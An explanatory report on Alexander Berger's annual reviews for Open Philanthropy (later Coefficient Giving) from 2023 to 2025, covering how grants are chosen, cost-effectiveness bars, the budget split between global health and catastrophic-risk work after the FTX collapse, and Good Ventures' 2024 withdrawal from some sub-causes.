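# Open Philanthropy's annual reviews by Alexander Berger, 2023–2025

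## What the reviews are and who decides how the money is spent

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that studies where charitable money would do the most good and recommends grants for wealthy donors to fund. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The grants pay for malaria nets, vaccine research, farm animal welfare campaigns and housing reform. They also pay for work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Open Philanthropy has funded this work since 2015 and is now among its largest donors.

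Each year, Open Philanthropy's chief executive publishes a review of the past year and plans for the next. Alexander Berger is the sole author of three of these reviews: *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (May 2023), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (March 2024) and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, which followed in March 2026, is a rather different document. Because the titles are easy to confuse, this report refers to each review by its publication date. For example, the May 2023 review is the one that looks back on 2022.

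### Who recommends and who decides

The organisation began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. Berger and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set it up to consider a wider range of giving opportunities than GiveWell did. The project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017.

Tuna explained the arrangement in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with a Stanford centre that studies philanthropy. She and Moskovitz had a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. Most people told them to follow their passions, which did not help much. So they worked with GiveWell to build a research team that other donors could eventually use too, instead of hiring foundation staff. Good Ventures still says it has no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

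Open Philanthropy's staff therefore find a grant, investigate it and review it internally, and Good Ventures then decides whether to pay for it. In the March 2024 review, Berger said bluntly that Open Philanthropy is not a foundation and does not ultimately control the couple's money. The donors' involvement has varied. In the earliest days, staff emailed Tuna for approval. Later they made many decisions on their own, and by 2024 the donors were taking a closer interest again.

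Tuna and Moskovitz, who own most of the money, also help to govern the organisation that advises them on it. Both were founding members of Open Philanthropy's board, and Tuna chairs the organisation. When Berger writes "we decided", "we" may therefore include the donors. The largest decision in the reviews, how to split the budget between causes, began as a staff recommendation to the two of them.

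### How staff choose causes and grants

Staff judge causes by three tests. A cause is important if it substantially affects a large number of individuals. It is neglected if others, especially other philanthropists, give it little attention relative to its size. It is tractable if a funder sees clear opportunities to support progress. Lead poisoning in poorer countries scores very high on neglect. By estimates Berger cites, it kills more people than malaria but used to attract less than 0.5% as much philanthropic and aid money.

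One test alone is a poor guide. Tuna pointed out that a problem can be neglected precisely because nobody can make progress on it. Importance alone can mislead too. In 2014 and 2015, for example, Open Philanthropy staff picked US immigration policy largely for its importance. By May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger conceded in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that they had never had a clear theory of how to win political support for much higher immigration, and they stopped treating it as a full focus area.

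The causes fall into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) covers global health, farm animals, science, housing and economic growth. Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), called "Longtermism" until 2023, covers AI risk, biosecurity and the training of people for both. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* (2021), Karnofsky distinguished the two teams by the evidence available to them. The GHW team relies on track records and expects to recognise success or failure within about ten years. The GCR team works where there is little evidence, and some of its key premises may stay unclear for decades. The GHW team measured how much a grant adds to health or wellbeing, while the GCR team measured how much it raises the chance of a very long-lasting, good future. Through 2022, about 70% of the money went to GHW and 30% to GCR.

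A cause that passes the three tests gets a programme, but each grant must also clear the cost-effectiveness bar, which is the minimum good per dollar that staff must expect from a grant before they recommend it. In GHW, staff measure good in units, each equal to the value of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. They assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. A dollar given to someone living on $500 a year counts for about 100 units.

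By March 2024, after an increase, the bar was roughly 2,000 units per dollar. Berger translated this as one extra year of healthy life for about every $50, which implies that staff value a healthy year at about $100,000 in the same units. Giving cash to that person on $500 a year would reach a twentieth of the bar, counting only the recipient's gain.

Berger worked through two examples in March 2025 while answering questions on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. By then the bar had risen slightly, to about 2,100.

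- Staff valued one additional home in a very expensive American city at just over $400,000. A grant to housing campaigners therefore clears the bar if Berger's team expects it to produce a home for every $200 or so.
- They valued average spending on scientific research at 70 units per dollar. A grant for science policy must then do about 30 times as much good as simply paying for research.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. The estimate for research ranged from 50 to 330 units, depending on the model and on how much harm one expects from new science. Berger thought it reasonable to doubt whether grants can achieve a multiple of 30. He also writes about a bar for GCR grants and about raising it, but the main text of the reviews gives no comparable exchange rate that an outsider could use to check a grant.

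The bar is closely tied to the marginal grant, the next one staff would recommend if they had a little more money. In the March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that an additional dollar should do about the same good in any of the funds, and that money should move between funds when it doesn't. Suppose the next dollar for vaccines does 3,000 units of good and the next dollar for housing does 2,000. Moving a dollar from housing to vaccines gains 1,000 units. Further moves gain less because the best vaccine grants run out, and they gain nothing once the next dollar does the same good in both fields. Where data are lacking, Berger assumes that 1% less money in a field makes the next grant there about 1% more valuable.

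An excellent record is therefore not enough to justify a bigger budget, because a programme's next grant may still be mediocre. In 2024 Berger planned to apply the rule directly, by having GHW programmes bid for extra money based on their next-best grants.

This approach has limits. The two portfolios have no common unit, so comparing them takes judgement, and money from a donor who cares only about lead poisoning cannot move to AI. By 2026 Berger was also concerned that many of the best grants, though far above the funding bar, existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or more or less built an organisation. That work takes time staff could spend finding the best use of the next dollar.

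### From Karnofsky's reviews to Berger's

Coefficient Giving's *Blogs* page lists annual reviews going back to March 2017. Karnofsky wrote the first five alone. He and Berger co-wrote the May 2022 review, and Berger has written every one since.

The reviews changed author as Karnofsky gradually handed leadership to Berger. Berger had led the early work on US policy and then most of what became GHW. In June 2021 he became co-chief executive with Karnofsky, and each ran one portfolio and reported to the board. Karnofsky went on leave on 8 March 2023 to work on safety standards for AI, so Berger was temporarily in sole charge when he wrote the May 2023 review, which covered the change under the heading of a "potential" transition. The transition became permanent that July. Karnofsky announced it in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) and became Director of AI Strategy.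 He left for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in April 2024.

Someone from the other half of the organisation thus took charge of the half that dealt with AI. Berger admits in the 2026 letter that he at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. The leadership below him also changed. Emily Oehlsen took over GHW in July 2023, and by March 2025 she was President and oversaw biosecurity and AI. She and Berger were the only members of the March 2025 leadership team who had also been on it a year earlier.

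The form of the reviews changed almost as much. The May 2023 review still follows Karnofsky's pattern of quoting a goal from the previous year and then reporting the result. Open Philanthropy had planned to double its 2021 grants of $400 million in 2022 and triple them, to $1.2 billion, by 2025. It granted $650 million in 2022, after a fall in the stock market, and Berger dropped the targets for later years. He had wanted to hire grantmakers in three more new areas and did so in two. Open Philanthropy hired 38 people in total, against a plan for more than 30.

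In March 2024 the scorecard disappeared. Berger wrote at greater length, explained why priorities had shifted and gave a section to lessons learned. The account of lead poisoning is the most instructive, because no single step in it looks foolish:

1. Staff had lead in view as a possible cause from 2019, and a report they commissioned came out in 2021. They held back because GiveWell was already making grants.
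2. In July 2022 the person who had led GiveWell's lead work joined Open Philanthropy. Nine more months of study followed.
3. In March 2023 they were about to advertise for someone to run a programme, and waited again until the budget was settled.
4. A dedicated budget line came six months later. Between the 2021 report and the new programme they had made three lead-related grants.

Berger called the delay an understandable mistake. He also regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, a grand event venue near Oxford that critics mocked as an "effective altruist castle". He had judged that the purchase posed little risk to Open Philanthropy itself, but had overlooked the damage to the reputations of people who had no part in it. By the time of the review, Open Philanthropy had asked the owner to sell the venue.

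The March 2025 review is written in the same style, and Berger's main admission in it is that Open Philanthropy was slow to spend on AI safety. The 2026 letter also drops the programme-by-programme reports. Berger calls it "a more personal reflection" and says of the goals for 2025, "I honestly think we crushed it". The later documents are more candid about reasoning than the May 2023 review and much better to read, but they make it harder to hold anyone to a plan, because readers now have to find the previous year's promises and check for themselves whether they were kept.

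All three reviews also appeared on the EA Forum. The 2024 and 2025 posts were excerpts that referred readers to the organisation's site for the rest. The May 2023 post included text from the body of the review as well as the opening summary.

### How much money and how many people

Open Philanthropy gave more than $640 million in over 800 grants in 2024, according to its *Press Kit*. The main text of the March 2025 review doesn't include a total for that year.

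| Year | Total giving | Word used | Staff | Source for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over $400 million | recommended | 27 hires since the previous review | Karnofsky and Berger, May 2022 |
| 2022 | over $650 million | recommended | 38 hires since the previous review | Berger, May 2023 |
| 2023 | over $750 million | annual giving | about 110 in March 2024 | Berger, March 2024 |
| 2024 | over $640 million | directed | nearly 150 at the end of the year | Open Philanthropy, press kit |
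| 2025 | over $1 billion | directed | about 70 hires planned for 2026 | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |

Giving fell by about 15% in 2024 on the published figures, from $750 million to $640 million. That fits Berger's statement in the letter that giving grew by "over 50%" in 2025, because a billion dollars is 56% more than $640 million but only a third more than $750 million. Smaller grants to GiveWell's recommended charities probably explain much of the drop. Good Ventures gave $155 million on GiveWell's recommendations in 2023, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities GiveWell recommended.

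The actual fall may be smaller. Good Ventures says it gave $575 million to Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, compared with Berger's figure of $750 million. Other donors may account for part of the gap, and the two figures may also count grants at different stages. For 2024, Berger attributes about 15% of the funds "raised or directed" to other donors, which would leave roughly $545 million from Good Ventures. By that rough estimate, the foundation's giving fell by about 5%.

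Berger adds to the difficulty by not defining his verbs. "Recommended" describes advice to a donor. "Directed", used in the later documents, includes other donors' money, which made up over $200 million of the 2025 total. "Committed" suggests a promise, which the donor may pay out over several years. For technical AI safety in 2024, he reported roughly $50 million "committed" in one document and $46 million of "giving" in the next.

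Timing can affect the totals far more than that. The 2021 total appears to include a $300 million pledge to GiveWell's recommendations, part of which was still unassigned in May 2022. The highlights listed for 2022 include a $48.8 million grant for water treatment in Malawi that came out of that pledge. Outsiders also can't rebuild the totals from Open Philanthropy's public grants database, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

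## The market fall, the FTX collapse and the new division of the budget

Open Philanthropy's donors were near the height of their wealth when it planned to triple its grants by 2025. Their available assets, the wealth that Open Philanthropy expects to direct over time, had fallen by about 40% by July 2022, and in the May 2023 review Berger put the loss for the whole year at almost half. Much of the loss came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which Moskovitz has gradually been selling. By March 2024 the assets had regained about half of the loss and stood at about 75% of their level at the end of 2021.

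The second shock came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its customers learned that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had defrauded them. Bankman-Fried also funded the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a large donor to work on AI risk and pandemics. Some of its grantees had made plans around money that never arrived, or that they had to give back. Open Philanthropy had received nothing from FTX and invited these grantees to apply to it instead. But its own staff had planned on the Future Fund eventually granting tens of billions of dollars, a forecast Berger now describes as very wrong. Without that money, their estimate of future funding for GCR work fell by more than half.

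Before the market fell, the 70/30 split between GHW and longtermist work had required little choice. Longtermist staff spent roughly what they could find good uses for, and there was enough money for GHW to grow as well. Afterwards, any extra money for one side clearly had to come from the other. In the autumn of 2022 the leadership decided to reconsider the split.

### The pause and the new longtermist bar

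Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, described how he and his colleagues had set the new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists. They included some grants by FTX-linked funders. For any two grants, the one they would keep if they could make only one ranked higher.
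2. They estimated how much they could spend each year. With a real return of 5%, a funder who spends 8% of its starting capital every year runs out in about 20 years. At 5.5% the money lasts about 50 years, so even a large change in the time horizon changes the annual budget only moderately. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of all the money.
3. They divided the ranking into tiers and decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

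About 40% of the money in Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would still get funding. He called the exercise "very messy", and it relied heavily on intuition. The exercise also explains why outsiders have no number for the GCR bar, because staff define the bar by comparison with particular grants they know. Readers asked him to publish the ranking, and several grantees offered to make their own tiers public.

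### Wytham Abbey

The grant for Wytham Abbey no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding after FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, bought the venue in April 2022. Open Philanthropy supported the purchase with £17 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Berger says FTX's huge commitments at the time made money look abundant and lowered the bar.

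Berger doesn't consider that a mistake in itself. If all of a funder's past grants still look good after its expected money halves, it was probably too cautious before. He does regret the reputational damage, which he could have foreseen under either bar.

Critics suspected that reputation was also the real reason for the sale. In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the forum user Habryka argued that selling made no economic sense if the house had to stand empty or be sold at a large discount. Max Daniel, who evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy, replied that he had compared its running costs with the benefits of cheaper events, better events, and events that would not otherwise have happened. He said the costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay under the new bar, though the project would have comfortably passed the old one.

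Daniel ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations but outside the top three. He also conceded that if the other figures had looked better, he would have examined the wider reputational damage more closely and probably considered it a fairly strong reason not to fund the venue. So the venue seems to have lost its funding because it fell below the bar, but a slightly better one might still have lost its funding because of the reputational damage. Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, less than it had paid.

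### Why a smaller budget favoured GCR

Staff spent 2023 preparing a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide the budget. They concluded that additional money should go to GCR if they could find good enough grants. Berger published the reasoning, which relied mainly on two arguments, in March 2024.

One argument concerns which grants lose funding when the bar rises. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, had already used it to compare GiveWell's charities with other GHW grants. In their example, a charity that distributes bed nets can spend another $10 million almost as well as the last, perhaps in a district with slightly less malaria, so its value per dollar falls only from 1,100 units to 1,000. A charity that researches malaria treatments may struggle to find more scientists, and its value per dollar falls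 from 2,000 to 500. Many bed-net grants therefore lie close to the bar, while research grants tend to lie far above or far below it. Berger later applied the same reasoning to the two portfolios, treating GHW grants as clustered near the bar and GCR grants as more spread out.

This example uses twelve invented grants of $10 million each. Each grant's score is its value per dollar relative to its own portfolio's bar, which starts at 100.

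| Portfolio | Scores of the six grants | Spending with the bar at 100 | Spending with the bar at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHW | 210, 130, 115, 108, 102, 95 | $50 million | $20 million |
| GCR | 900, 400, 250, 40, 15, 5 | $30 million | $30 million |

If the donors can afford only $50 million instead of $80 million, raising the bar to 120 cuts spending by the required $30 million, all of it from GHW.

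This requires both bars to rise by the same proportion, which nobody can check without a common unit. The wide spread of GCR grants may also be partly estimation error, since a change in the risk of catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the number of lives saved by nets, and bad estimates scatter even when the grants are equally good. Karnofsky's ranking is also a problem for the argument. The new longtermist bar disqualified about 45% of the money in recent grants, so a lot of that money can't have been far above the old bar, unless the bar rose enormously. Within GHW, the argument fits GiveWell's charities much better than it fits research and advocacy.

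The other argument is about the Future Fund's missing money. Berger's rule of thumb, that 1% less money makes the next grant about 1% more valuable, amounts to assuming logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, total spending of S in a field does k × ln(S) of good, where k is a constant for that field. The next dollar then does k/S of good, so if a field expects $30 billion and $18 billion of it disappears, the next dollar becomes 30/12 = 2.5 times as valuable.

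As a second invented example, suppose GHW and GCR have the same k, and Open Philanthropy has $20 billion to divide between them. Nobody else funds GHW, but the Future Fund will put $10 billion into GCR. The next dollar does the same good in both fields when their total funding is equal.

| Situation | Open Philanthropy to GHW | Open Philanthropy to GCR | Future Fund to GCR | Value of the next dollar |
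|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shocks | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| Future Fund gone | $10 billion | $10 billion | none | 1.5 |
| Open Philanthropy's assets also down 40% | $6 billion | $6 billion | none | 2.5 |

In the last row, the bar is two and a half times as high as at the start, yet Open Philanthropy gives GCR slightly more than before. GHW loses more than half its money in the example. Similarly, by early 2023 Karnofsky had raised the longtermist bar but expected longtermist spending to stay flat or grow, because so many good projects had lost their other funder.

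A weakness of this argument is that it treats money as the only scarce input. If a field is short of people who can run projects or assess grants, the next dollar may be worth little more than before. The argument also holds only if funders pick the best grants first, as Berger notes, and he writes of the "rashness and profligacy" of some GCR funding in the FTX era. If much of the lost money would have gone to poor projects, its loss raises the value of the next dollar by less than the formula implies. The Future Fund's billions were also only a forecast, so the collapse partly corrected an error in Open Philanthropy's planning, since GCR had always needed the money more than staff thought.

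Berger found the boom in AI harder to weigh. After ChatGPT, AI risk received far more public attention but little new philanthropic money. New laws and government safety institutes were signs that progress had become easier. Berger also came to expect larger effects from AI, as some colleagues already did.

### What they decided

Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the GHW bar, from 1,100–1,200 units per dollar in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000, or about $50 per year of healthy life. In October 2023 it gave three reasons: the fall in assets, the planned shift towards GCR, and success in finding new GHW programmes with high expected returns. Because programme officers already had commitments covering about 75% of the in-house GHW spending projected for 2024, the new bar mattered most for new programmes and for GiveWell. Staff expected to make some in-house grants that their own leaders thought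 fell below the bar.

For GCR, Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar and aimed to roughly double spending "over the next few years", if it could find enough grants that cleared the bar. Berger estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by around 50% a year, enough to double it in less than two years, though he saw signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the GCR bar or move the money elsewhere, and he left that choice open. He gave no new percentages to replace 70/30. Because the spending target was conditional and had no starting figure or deadline, it would be hard to show that Open Philanthropy had missed it.

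### How long the GiveWell plans lasted

The money for GiveWell's recommendations makes a better test, because Open Philanthropy announced actual amounts.

| Announced | Available assets | GHW bar, units per dollar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | near the end-2021 level | below the 2022 bar | $300 million for 2021; tentatively $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023 |
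| July 2022 | down about 40% since the end of 2021 | 1,100–1,200 | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | down about a third since the end of 2021 | just over 2,000 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | up about 50% since the end of 2023 | about 2,000 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | – | about 1,000 | $1 billion for 2026 |
| November 2026 | – | – | a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 |

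In late 2021, funding of $500 million a year was expected to continue indefinitely, according to Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021). Open Philanthropy (2021) had reserved the right to change the figure if its assets, funding bar or other opportunities changed materially, and all three did. Its 2022 allocation was $350 million, even though GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of strong opportunities, more than the $430 million expected. Berger felt partly responsible for the shortfall because the talk of $500 million had led some other donors to hold back.

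The October 2023 commitment came to $100 million a year, the same level as in 2020. In 2024, Open Philanthropy directed slightly less than that, $87 million, to GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell warned that it would need strong growth in other donations to fill the gap. It had projected $421 million from other donors for 2024 but raised $307 million.

Open Philanthropy had also expected GiveWell's next-best grants to be up to 30% less cost-effective than its own bar. It later revised that comparison, as Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains. Researchers from the two organisations had assessed samples of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but for Coefficient Giving's grants, its own researchers' estimates were about three times as high as those of GiveWell's researchers, compared with 1.27 times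 in 2022. GiveWell's researchers were more sceptical about policy and research grants whose success is hard to predict.

Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6. It also learned that health accounted for 77% of the benefits from GiveWell's grants, rather than the assumed 50%, and it values health more highly than GiveWell does. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. The 2023 cut was therefore probably deeper than Coefficient Giving's current method would support. Staff acknowledge that the earlier factor was likely too small.

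By July 2026, $175 million for the year had become $1 billion. Staff gave their reasons in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026):

- They expected much more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and from other donors. If new donors will soon fund the cheapest ways to save lives, money held back until then will buy less. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums.
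- AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed sum sooner.
- Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster.

They chose GiveWell because its grants scale easily and add little work for Coefficient Giving's staff. They also wanted the next dollar to do about as much good at GiveWell as in their own programmes. GiveWell had already lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving's new GHW bar of 1,000 units was equivalent to about 4.5 times that benchmark. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and it had committed $418 million in grants in 2025.

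The clustering argument predicts these swings. With logarithmic returns, doubling the bar would halve spending, but between 2022 and 2023 the bar rose by a factor of about 1.75 and the annual GiveWell allocation fell by a factor of 3.5. In 2026 the bar halved and the allocation rose almost sixfold. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because staff used the argument to set the allocations.

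Staff described the $1 billion as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But four months later, on 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's ordinary grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. This brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, compared with a little over $1 billion in the previous decade.

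The new plan again relies on a forecast about other people's volatile fortunes. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, points to share listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies as the likely source of new giving. Open Philanthropy also once expected tens of billions from FTX. Coefficient Giving's staff are much more open about the risk this time. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), they explain that the forecast is the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. They think the result could be close to zero. In that case, the lives saved in the meantime would still count, but charities that expanded would have to shrink again.

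Some people object to the priority itself. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva argues that donations would do far more good over ten years in areas such as AI and biosecurity.

In March 2024 Berger expected to revisit the split between GHW and GCR before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a result by early December. The July and September announcements explain why GHW is growing, and the July one adds that AI work is growing rapidly too, but neither gives a new split. The portfolios may also share some of their gains. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that the charity, which provides many of the bed nets, stands to receive some of the proceeds from GCR investments. The question of the split became urgent in 2022 because money had run short. There is much less pressure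 to answer it now that Moskovitz is, as Dalva quotes him, "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories".

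## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas and the search for other donors

In the March 2024 review, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. He thought the couple still deferred to staff about as much as they should, and he expected that to continue. Three months later, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in which it had been funding grants on Open Philanthropy's advice.

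### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In its June 2024 announcement, Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme and still planned to give more in its existing areas, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. According to the announcement, Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

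Good Ventures said it was withdrawing because rapid expansion had stretched it too thin. Each new cause and sub-cause took up its leaders' time and energy, which earlier plans had not allowed for. It wanted fewer strategies that its leaders believed in more. It conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped that other donors would take some of them.

Berger announced the withdrawal on the EA Forum and apologised to the affected grantees, including for Open Philanthropy's failure to foresee it. He said staff had wanted to explore new areas that Good Ventures would not fund, such as research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for GCR work, and warned that staff would now apply a higher bar to grants that might take up too much of the donors'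 limited attention.

This rule counts the donors' attention as well as their money, so small, unusual grants do badly even when they are very cost-effective. Suppose the bar is 2,000 units per dollar. One grant puts $1 million into insect welfare at 3,000 units per dollar but needs 40 hours of the donors' attention. Another puts $10 million into vaccines at 2,200 units per dollar and needs one hour. Compared with spending the same money exactly at the bar, the insect grant gains 1 billion units and the vaccine grant gains 2 billion. The insect grant does more good per dollar, but the vaccine grant gains 80 times as much per hour of the donors' time.

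Neither organisation appears to have published a list of the areas. One forum commenter named wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and possibly some gene editing. According to another reply, the farm animal budget would not shrink, because the money would move to other work within the same programme.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave the most concrete account of lost funding. Good Ventures' money had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months, including research on farmed shrimp and insects. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also believed it had lost significant money for research on digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative.

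The percentages are accurate but not very informative. Based on the two published totals for 2023, 5% is $29 million to $38 million a year, which is a small amount for Good Ventures but could be most of the money in a very small field. Percentages of existing grants also leave out any area Good Ventures had not yet entered.

### The dispute between Habryka and Moskovitz

The longest argument under Berger's post was between Moskovitz and Oliver Habryka, who had also criticised the sale of Wytham Abbey. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community interested in reasoning and AI risk that overlaps with effective altruism. He had a stake because Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong.

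Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. An older copy of his user page shows many of them under his name, and other participants quoted several more as his. He withdrew one reply, about reputation, because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. That reply isn't reliable evidence of his motives.

Habryka argued that the cuts involved little money but fell on "the heart of the intellectual community" behind most of the movement's impact. He thought that people who aim to control AI systems without asking whether those systems have moral value had seriously lost their way. He admitted that he knew little about the details, but the policy seemed to him to work more like a blacklist than a narrowing of priorities. He wanted Moskovitz to judge projects by their effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so.

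Moskovitz replied that he didn't have the time. He couldn't know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust people by default. He didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He had first tried to make finer distinctions, but his impressions of a grant when it was made didn't predict its outcome well enough, so he used broad categories. "Blacklist" is a harsh word for this, but Habryka had a point, because a rule that excludes a whole category also excludes its best projects without anyone having to look at them.

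Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was worried about bad publicity. He called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow description and listed other costs, such as energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he described as "more finite than capital". Moskovitz gave two examples:

- His political giving made him anxious about retribution. He believed in that work, so he accepted the cost.
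- Insect welfare was different. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of areas like this kept growing. He would rather see someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

The examples are a partial answer to a commenter who had asked why digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, and who suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not being persuaded. Moskovitz more or less agreed that limited capacity and lack of conviction were connected, since he found it harder to spend energy on areas he wasn't convinced by.

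He also felt responsible for what his money did. He didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He blamed the rationalists' habit of "decoupling" (judging an idea apart from its associations) for accommodating such people. He said he couldn't control the norms effective altruists chose, only whether he funded them.

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large lump sum to an independent grantmaker and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the candidate. Habryka agreed that the reputational risk would remain, but thought an endowment would have made the field less dependent on one donor.

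Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed most sharply about what attracts other donors. Moskovitz had seen the movement lose appeal among other funders as it expanded into stranger areas, and he thought the two were related. Habryka thought research on strange questions had drawn in donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and that without it there would be less money and less interest from talented people.

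Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from building grant programmes for other donors to use. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for these, since he was already giving through them. Habryka answered that the purpose had been to bring in donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. When FTX appeared, he had felt that the field was at last getting more than one large donor.

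### How far the limits reached

Berger and Habryka disagreed about how much the change would constrain staff. Habryka was confident that most of them would report a huge shift and say they could no longer make some of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the change was "non-trivial" but said that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgement. He pointed out that staff had never been free to approve grants alone, but confirmed that Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits of the exits.

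Staff may have avoided more grants than the formal limits required. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka claimed that a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, staff would hold back borderline grants that the donors might have accepted, without the donors ever learning of them. The hosts describe the episode as rather one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but supplied a written response. But in the forum discussion, Moskovitz had accepted Habryka's word that his decisions had a chilling effect. He hadn't intended this effect and promised to try to reduce it.

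Good Ventures partly reversed its position less than a year and a half after the exits. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced in an update to the forum post that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change and played down its importance, saying that staff could increasingly find other donors for promising work that did not suit Good Ventures.

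The update bears on an earlier dispute about whether Open Philanthropy was willing to fund anything even close to the political right. Habryka had claimed it was not. Another commenter called this false, and others mentioned past grants to a centrist think tank with libertarian roots and to an American conservative group working on criminal justice. If Good Ventures would consider a "wider range" of such work in 2025, it had probably been ruling out some of it previously, though not necessarily all.

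Wild animals and invertebrates were not in the update. By September 2026, however, Berger was defending shrimp welfare, among other causes, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said that being weird is a disadvantage, but that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument and little support from voters or markets. Smith doesn't report who funds the shrimp work.

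### Planned stage or forced move?

In June 2024, Berger wrote that the exits had accelerated the organisation's plans to work with other donors. In the March 2025 review, he instead wrote that Open Philanthropy had always wanted to serve many donors and had spent its first decade preparing to spend Good Ventures' money at the scale its founders wanted. With that on track, it could work with others. The review doesn't mention the exits, either in the main text or in its three footnotes, which cover a merger of two programmes, Tuna's job title and opposition to AI regulation.

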